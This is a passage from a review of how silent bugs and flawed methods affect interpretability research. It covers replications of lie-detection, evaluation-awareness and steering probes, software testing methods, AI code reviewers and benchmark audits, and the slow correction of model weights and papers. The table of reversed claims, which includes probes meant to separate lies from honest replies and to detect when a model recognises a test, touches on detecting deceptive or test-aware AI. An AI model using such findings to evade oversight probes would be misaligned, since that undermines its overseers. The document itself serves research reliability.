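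Although DoLa's score was correct, Da Silva and colleagues found that the method clearly improved only two of the ten models they tested, Llama 7B and Pythia 6.9B. It lowered Qwen 2 72B's score from 0.63 to 0.46. DoLa is based on the assumption that correct facts emerge gradually from layer to layer, but in the models they examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers tended to jump at the same layer.

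The researchers tested two other steering methods on simple tasks such as translating words or naming capitals, using up to 36 models. Each method extracts a vector from prompts with worked examples and inserts it into a prompt without any. With default settings, one of the methods, function vectors, reached 90% of the accuracy of a prompt with five examples in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. After a search for better settings, it did so in 52%. So in about a third of the combinations, someone using the default settings would have blamed the method for a poor choice of settings. The researchers left Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 out of some tests because Hugging Face had changed how it handled caching and tokens.

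*Detection Without Correction* (2026) steered seven models along the direction of a probe that detects factual errors. No wrong answer became right at any of the six steering strengths. The probe may have found something that accompanies errors without causing them, or the steering may have been too crude, since it changed only one layer at one position. There would also be zero corrections if the steering vector was never applied to the model, and a control like DeLeeuw and colleagues' banana latent would reveal that failure.

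Controls can also fail unnoticed. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that each steering vector was supposed to beat a random vector before entering the study, but the code recorded this condition without applying it. The code admitted vectors based only on the size of their effect.

### How the conclusions fared

The table sorts these cases by outcome and leaves out the evaluation harness errors described earlier. "Defect" means wrong code or damaged data. "Method" includes datasets whose design lets a probe rely on a shortcut, because correcting individual entries wouldn't remove the shortcut.

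| Outcome | Claim, with figures before and after | Fault | Found by | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Activations separate lies from honest replies (AUC 1.000, then 1.000) | Lie prompts were longer | *Rift* | Method |
| Unchanged | Main result on deceptive mechanisms, with one interpretation retracted | Records from different conditions matched | *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* | Defect |
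| Unchanged | Evaluation probes respond to format (55–70%, then 94–95%) | Answers left in rewritten prompts | Devbunova | Defect |
| Size changed | Evaluation awareness rises with model size (correlation 0.600, then 0.561) | Best layer chosen after scoring | Noël | Method |
| Size changed | DoLa makes Llama 7B more truthful (gain 0.23, then 0.11) | Softmax missing from the scoring | Da Silva and colleagues | Defect |
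| Size changed | SAE probes beat ordinary ones (19.6% of tasks, then 8.7%) | Weak baseline | Kantamneni and colleagues | Method |
| Reversed | Instruction probe detects falsehoods in role-play (AUC 0.862, then 0.438) | Prompt revealed the label | von Klinski and colleagues | Method |
| Reversed | Probe recognises tests (94.5% false alarms on reformatted chat) | Format revealed the label | Devbunova | Method |
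| Reversed on most models | DoLa improves truthfulness | Wrong assumption about layers | Da Silva and colleagues | Method |
| Withdrawn | Mistral result and minimum model size for a probe | Several, including a duplicate token | Yen | Unclear |
| Unknown | Sign of the link between evaluation awareness and size | Swapped axes in two files | Noël | Probably a defect |
| Unknown | Steering carries over from chat to agents | Control never ran | *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* | Defect |

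Only the DoLa scoring error ties a changed figure in someone else's published work to a confirmed defect. Every confirmed reversal came from the method. One explanation is that defects seldom matter much. Random errors tend to average out, as the formula for wrong labels suggests, and something similar happens with steering vectors. A common way to make one is to subtract the average activation of one group of examples from that of another. If a share e of the examples are in the wrong group at random, the vector v becomes

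(1 − 2e)v

which points in the same direction but is shorter. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) found this pattern in experiments, where random corruption hardly turned the vector but did shrink it. The loss of length can still weaken steering, but a user can compensate by increasing the strength. Neither argument applies to a missing softmax or swapped axes, which push every result the same way.

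The other explanation is that few people look for defects. Outsiders found only two of the faults marked as defects or probable defects, and they needed published code or files. Noël could reanalyse only the two studies that had released enough material. Researchers reported the other defects in their own work, in more detail than most papers give about their mistakes.

Most replications would also miss a bug in the original. von Klinski and colleagues retrained all eight probes, so an error in the original weights or code could have disappeared unnoticed. If a rebuilt probe scores lower than the published one, researchers would naturally suspect the new test data. The small number of known defects is therefore poor evidence that defects are rare. There is better evidence that flawed methods have done more damage than bugs, because the confounds in these probes caused much larger changes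 than any confirmed bug and would remain even if all the code were correct.

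## Evidence on how silent errors are caught, repaired and announced

Most replications would miss a bug in the original code, so somebody usually has to look for it deliberately. Software engineers have tested several methods for finding such bugs, mainly on machine-learning libraries and scientific programs. Their results are only a rough guide to how well the same methods would work on SAE loaders or probes.

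### Two implementations, one input

Differential testing runs two independent implementations on the same input and treats any disagreement as a possible bug. Hatton did this with nine seismic packages, and TransformerLens's tests do it when they compare its version of a model with Hugging Face's.

Suppose an SAE with two latents was trained on activations divided by 10. Its encoder copies the two entries of the input, and each latent is zero unless its copied entry exceeds 1.5. A reference loader divides each activation by 10 first. A faster loader works on raw activations, which is fine if somebody also raises the threshold to 15, but here somebody forgot to do so.

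| Raw activation | Reference loader | Faster loader, output divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| (20, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (20, 10) | (2, 0) | (2, 1) |

Only the second input exposes the fault, so a test needs varied inputs. The tester doesn't have to know the right answer, only that the two loaders should agree. But the disagreement doesn't show which loader is wrong. *Muffin* (2022) describes a tool that compares several deep-learning libraries and takes a vote to find the faulty layer. The researchers then check the result by hand.

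Comparing implementations exposes a fault only if they don't share it. Many testing tools compare a library's output on an ordinary processor (CPU) with its output on a graphics processor (GPU), but both versions of the code may use the same wrong formula. *XAMT* (2025) compared different libraries instead and found several bugs that gave identical wrong results on both processors. One involved sorting values that were equal or nearly equal.

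Differential testing has found real bugs in machine-learning code for years. *Deep Learning Library Testing* (2024), a survey, credits an early tool, CRADLE, with finding 12 bugs by running Keras models on three libraries. A later tool that compared training as well as finished models found 39 bugs.

Developers also have to spend time on disagreements that turn out to be harmless. *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (2026) looked for crashes and differences between CPU and GPU results. Developers rejected one of its reports because the two processors use different numerical libraries, which round differently. *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing* (2026) extended the XAMT tool to seven libraries.

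| Study | What it compared | Reports | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing Differential Testing With LLMs For Testing Deep Learning Libraries* | Library functions and equivalents written by a language model | 71 | 59 (83%) |
| *XAMT* | Five libraries | 17 | 12 (71%) |
| *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* | CPU and GPU | 26 | 18 (69%) |
| *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing* | Seven libraries | 72 | 25 (35%) |

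A report may be unconfirmed only because developers haven't answered it, so it isn't necessarily a false alarm. In the first study, developers answered all 71 reports and rejected 12. Repeating a comparison in 64-bit arithmetic, as TransformerLens's guide recommends, would filter out many rounding differences before anyone files a report.

### Changing the input in a predictable way

When no second implementation exists, testers can use metamorphic testing. They change the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then check for that effect.

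A good way to test a script that computes variance explained is to add the same number to every activation and every reconstruction, which should leave the score unchanged. Suppose two activations are 1 and 3, and the SAE reconstructs them as 1 and 2. The total squared error is 1 and the total squared distance of the activations from their average is 2, so the score is 1 − 1/2 = 0.50. Adding 10 to all four numbers changes neither total, so the score should still be 0.50.

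| Numbers | Correct formula | Formula that forgets to subtract the average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| With 10 added to everything | 0.50 | 0.997 |

Both faulty scores look plausible, but the change between them reveals the bug. The same test would miss a script that wrongly used the variance of the error, because it would return 0.75 both times. Adding 10 to the reconstructions alone would catch this second bug, because the correct score would drop sharply while the faulty one stayed at 0.75.

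The tester's expectation can also be wrong. Doubling an activation doubles the latents only in an SAE without offsets or thresholds, so a tester who expected this of Gemma Scope would report a bug in a correct loader. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) lists mistaken expectations among the threats to its results. The study checked each expectation before running its tests, and in doing so found a real defect in print_tokens2, a standard benchmark program in software-testing research.

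In *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (2018), researchers planted faults in two image classifiers and tested for them by applying changes such as reordering the colour channels or rescaling the data. The tests caught 71% of the faults on average, but only 8 of 16 in the neural network, which is the closer match to interpretability code.

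*Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a literature review, reports that metamorphic tests of programs for solving differential equations found faults that tests on inputs with known answers could not. The main drawback is that experts must spend time working out which changes to the input have predictable effects on the output. The review also describes a statistical version for programs with random output, which researchers have used on healthcare simulations. This version might suit evaluation harnesses, since a model's answers often vary from run to run.

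### Code review by people

A code reviewer can spot a fault that no test triggers. According to *PLOS/Mozilla Scientific Code Review Pilot* (2013), dozens of studies since the 1970s had found review to be the most effective way to find bugs, but it was still rare in science. In 2013, the publisher PLOS and the software organisation Mozilla ran a month-long trial in which professional developers reviewed code from papers in *PLOS Computational Biology*. The trial is weak evidence because it relied on interviews with 11 developers and four of the people whose code they reviewed.

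*Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) surveyed 61 research software engineers, who write code for scientists and have formal training in software. They valued review for improving correctness and sharing knowledge, but said that time pressure and mismatched expectations hindered it. This survey, too, collected only opinions. In interpretability, the shortage of reviewers' time is probably the larger of these two obstacles, and AI models could ease it.

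### AI models as reviewers

*Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, by Thomas, describes a silent bug that ChatGPT spotted while checking a draft blog post. Thomas was comparing how well 16 small language models followed instructions after some extra training. The script was supposed to save each model's best weights and restore them at the end, but it saved only a reference to the live weights, which kept changing, so restoring them did nothing.

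Thomas fixed the bug and reran all 16 models. One rose from 11th to third and another from 15th to eighth, though Thomas suspects an earlier mistake in a training setting explains part of those two changes. OpenAI's two models still came first and second, so the main conclusion did not change.

Studies of AI review in ordinary software projects mostly measure whether developers act on the comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari et al., 2026) examined 54,713 comments by three AI agents in 341 Python projects. It excluded comments that only an AI had resolved and counted 71% of the rest as useful. It judged usefulness mainly by whether someone had marked the discussion as resolved, which developers can also do to dismiss a comment. An earlier study that it cites found that 60–70% of AI comments went unresolved, so the rate evidently depends a lot on the tools, the projects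 or the definition.

Developers who explained why they had not resolved a comment most often said that the suggestion was wrong or that the code was meant to work that way. Developers replied to only 1,056 of 15,652 unresolved comments, so the reasons for the others are unknown. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) also found large differences between 16 AI review tools. In both studies, comments with a code suggestion were more likely to lead to action.

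An accepted comment may concern something as minor as a variable's name, so these figures don't show how many wrong results AI reviewers prevent. Audits of benchmarks are more informative because researchers can compare the AI's findings with faults that experts have confirmed. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave language models each task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and software set-up, and asked them to find contradictions.

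Their audit of ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis, found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators confirmed. Nine subject experts had helped to validate the tasks before release. One task asked for molecules in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but its scoring script searched for the drug name "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instructions would have failed.

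Tu and colleagues also measured how many faults the models missed, using 50 biology tasks in which experts had independently corrected 24 faults. The best single model identified 13 of them exactly, and five models together identified 20. The five-model audit cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes.

It also produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates, and 272 didn't match any of the experts' corrections. Most of the 272 were minor or debatable warnings, but 24 pointed to five likely problems that the experts hadn't corrected. In one task, the reference solution dropped two samples without mentioning it, and all five models flagged this. Sorting through the 272 took a person under an hour, which is well worth it for a benchmark that other groups will rely on.

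Larger audits need more caution. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* used Claude Opus 4.7 to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and the model flagged major faults in 25.7% of them. In safety and alignment benchmarks, the figure was 42.2%, the highest of any field. People reviewed 56 of the major findings and judged 73% correct and another 18% partly correct. If 73% of all the major findings were correct, about 19% of all the tasks would have a major fault that the model had described correctly.

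The reviewed findings came from 12 benchmarks that companies use to promote new models, so the accuracy of the 42.2% figure for safety tests is unknown. Safety answers are often harder to score than mathematical ones, which could produce more real faults, more false alarms or both. The auditor also missed four of the 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line skills, fixed independently. It had found 14 exactly and three in part.

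AI auditors can also check other AI systems' work. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), AI agents re-analysed roughly 315 published finance papers, and a separate AI auditor checked the agents' code. The auditor initially found errors that made the estimates unreliable in the re-analyses of 49 papers. The agents had to fix these errors before the code could pass, but 14 other findings that could change an estimate were still unresolved at the end. These counts exclude any errors the auditor missed. An AI agent that writes interpretability experiments probably needs at least this much checking.

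*To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of 2,500 published AI papers, with an average of 4.66 per paper. Because the checker flags almost every paper, a flag alone doesn't help a reader decide whether to trust a paper's conclusions.

### How long repairs take

Reports of faults in open-source projects often stay open. *What Do Users Ask in Open-Source AI Repositories?* (2023) covers code released with AI papers. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) covers Galaxy, a platform for scientific data analysis. *Characterizing Issue Management in Runtime Systems* (2023) covers the software that runs programs written in various languages.

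| Projects | Issues | Closed | Median time to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 AI repositories | 24,953 | 67.5% | 5 days |
| Galaxy | 11,762 | 65.9% | 15 days |
| Runtime systems | 117,789 | 82.7% | 58 days |

The median times understate how long issues take to close because they exclude issues that are still open. Half of the closed issues in the AI repositories were closed within five days, but these make up only about a third of all issues. In Galaxy, the mean time to close was 164 days because a minority of issues took very long.

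Galaxy issues that mentioned an error took a median of 9.5 days, compared with 22.9 days for the others. A silent defect produces no error message to quote, so a report of one would probably fall into the slower group. Issues with checklists took a median of 105 days, perhaps because people use checklists to plan large jobs.

Alam and Roy (2025), in *What Drives Issue Resolution Speed?*, studied 21,116 issues in scientific workflow systems and found that issues with a label or an assigned developer closed faster. Only 7.8% of the 576 AI repositories used labels, and only 5.9% assigned issues to people. Reports with code examples were also more likely to be resolved. These are correlations, and maintainers may label the easy issues first, but a short script that reproduces the fault takes little effort to write and gives a maintainer something to test.

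Code released with academic papers gets less attention. *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?* (2023) found that repository owners replied to only about a fifth of issues. Even in the 47 repositories whose owners had replied at least once, the rate was 41%. Of the issues that owners replied to, 81% were closed. Many probes and small SAE suites come from repositories like these, maintained by a student who may since have moved on.

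Some projects use a program called Stale bot to close inactive items automatically. *Understanding the Helpfulness of Stale Bot for Pull-based Development* (2023) describes how it handles proposed code changes. The bot posts a warning after a set number of days without activity, then closes the item if nobody responds within a second period. Projects can apply the same rule to bug reports. A report of a silent defect that one user noticed and nobody else understood is the kind that would become inactive, and once closed it would count as resolved in the statistics above. By contrast, TransformerLens's six "implementation-inaccuracy" issues remained visible.

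### Dependence on a few maintainers

The "truck factor" of a project is the number of developers whose departure would put it at risk. *Myth* (2024) cites studies in which open-source projects typically depended on a few developers. In one study of 18 projects, 45% of the core developers stopped contributing for at least a year, and their chance of ever returning was between 35% and 55%.

TransformerLens is an example of this dependence. In 2025, its lead maintainer, Bryce Meyer, used Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects, to ask for $10,000 to work on the new loader for two months and $3,000 for a mentee. The full goal of $30,000 would have let Meyer manage the library for the rest of the year. One supporter pointed out that more than 500 public repositories used TransformerLens, including some from the safety organisations METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research.

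Neel Nanda, who created the library but no longer ran it, had already paid for two months and disclosed his connection to it. Meyer later reported that donors had funded full-time development until the end of the year. The money helped produce version 3, so a small sum achieved a lot. But the library still depended on a few donors and one developer, whom the same supporter called the best possible owner.

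Support from a company may reduce the risk. Some developers surveyed for *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) said that losing key people mattered less when a company backed the project. This is their opinion, and companies can change their priorities, as Google DeepMind did with SAE research.

### When shared weights and data change

Even after maintainers fix a fault, users may not hear about it. On Hugging Face, a model's files can change while its name stays the same, and someone who loads the model by name normally gets the latest files with no notice of what changed. In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) counted 524,419 changes to the weight files of 52,227 language models, or about ten per model. Only 3,471 of the models (6.6%) had a version number in their name.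 Many of the changes may have been first uploads or conversions to another file format, so the count doesn't show how often a model's behaviour changed.

Fixing the code on GitHub doesn't automatically update the weights on Hugging Face. Bloom could correct the ghost-gradient formula in minutes, for example, but the released SAEs would stay the same until somebody retrained them. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) compared activity on the two sites for 325 model families. Changes on GitHub took 15.8 days on average to show up as activity on Hugging Face. The most common pattern, found in 39.4% of families, was little overlapping activity and long delays. The study compared the timing of changes, not their content, so it doesn't show how many bug fixes never reached Hugging Face.

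*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) warns that a repository may contain the same weights in both an old and a new file format. If the owner updates only one copy, two users of the same model can get different results.

Nobody can recall model weights once people have downloaded them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers who release weights can't ensure that users adopt an update, whereas a company that hosts its own model can fix it for everyone at once. Withdrawing a dataset doesn't end its use either. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) cites a search that found 21 GitHub projects still using MS-Celeb-1M, a set of face photographs, after its withdrawal. According to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024), even Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements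 that many students learn on, circulated for years in versions with different numbers.

Users can protect themselves from unannounced changes by pinning, or requesting one exact version. On Hugging Face, they can do this by specifying a revision's identifier. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) also recommends pinning for commercial models, where a name such as "gpt-4o" may point to a newer model next month. Such a change can affect any latent labels or evaluation scores that come from a hosted model.

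*ScatSpotter* (2024), which describes an image dataset, gives identifiers computed from the data. Such an identifier can't lead to the wrong data, but it works only while somebody still hosts a copy. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses a permanent identifier for each release and lists the one it replaced, so readers with the old data can tell what they have.

Pinning a software version takes one line of code, but it keeps people on the faulty version after a fix. These users need an announcement that names the affected versions and explains what was wrong with the output. Papers also have to list the versions they used, or readers can't match them to the announcement. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026), which uses SAEs to compare a model's apparent beliefs with its explanations, lists the exact releases of SAELens, TransformerLens and four other pieces of software. If the SAELens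 maintainers announce a loading bug, readers can check whether it affects that paper. A complete record would also include the revision of each set of weights.

### Papers that keep the old numbers

A published number comes from one run of one version of the code, so a later patch doesn't correct it. Somebody has to rerun the experiment and publish a correction. This was easy for Thomas, who owned the code, the models and the blog. When a fault is in a shared library, its maintainers usually don't know which papers used it, and the researchers who used it may not know about the fault. Even HAL's maintainers, who had both the logs and the leaderboard, added notes about three errors but left the stored scores unchanged.

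Researchers also have less reason to correct a paper than a program. As *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026) argues, people expect software to have bugs and accept a patch as routine, but an error in a paper can damage a career. *Position* (2025), which calls for a conference track devoted to critiques, points out that the largest machine-learning conferences generally have no way to attach a correction to a published paper and can't compel anyone to withdraw one.

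No study appears to have counted how many papers that relied on faulty software were later corrected. The closest evidence comes from evolutionary computation, which solves problems by repeatedly varying and selecting candidate solutions. *Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2021) describes a bug that spread from one implementation of an algorithm to many other packages because people copied the code instead of writing their own, and that may have affected hundreds of papers. The same paper describes the number of published corrections in the field as "negligible" and adds that errors are more likely to survive if they make a method look good.

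Readers can overlook even a formal retraction. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) took a random sample of retracted papers from all fields and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, a public index of research. Of these, 212 (53%) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. OpenAlex correctly marked 392 of the 397 as retracted, so readers could have checked. Some of the later citations may have been criticisms, and others may come from papers that were already in press. The median retracted paper had one such citation, and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210 late citations.
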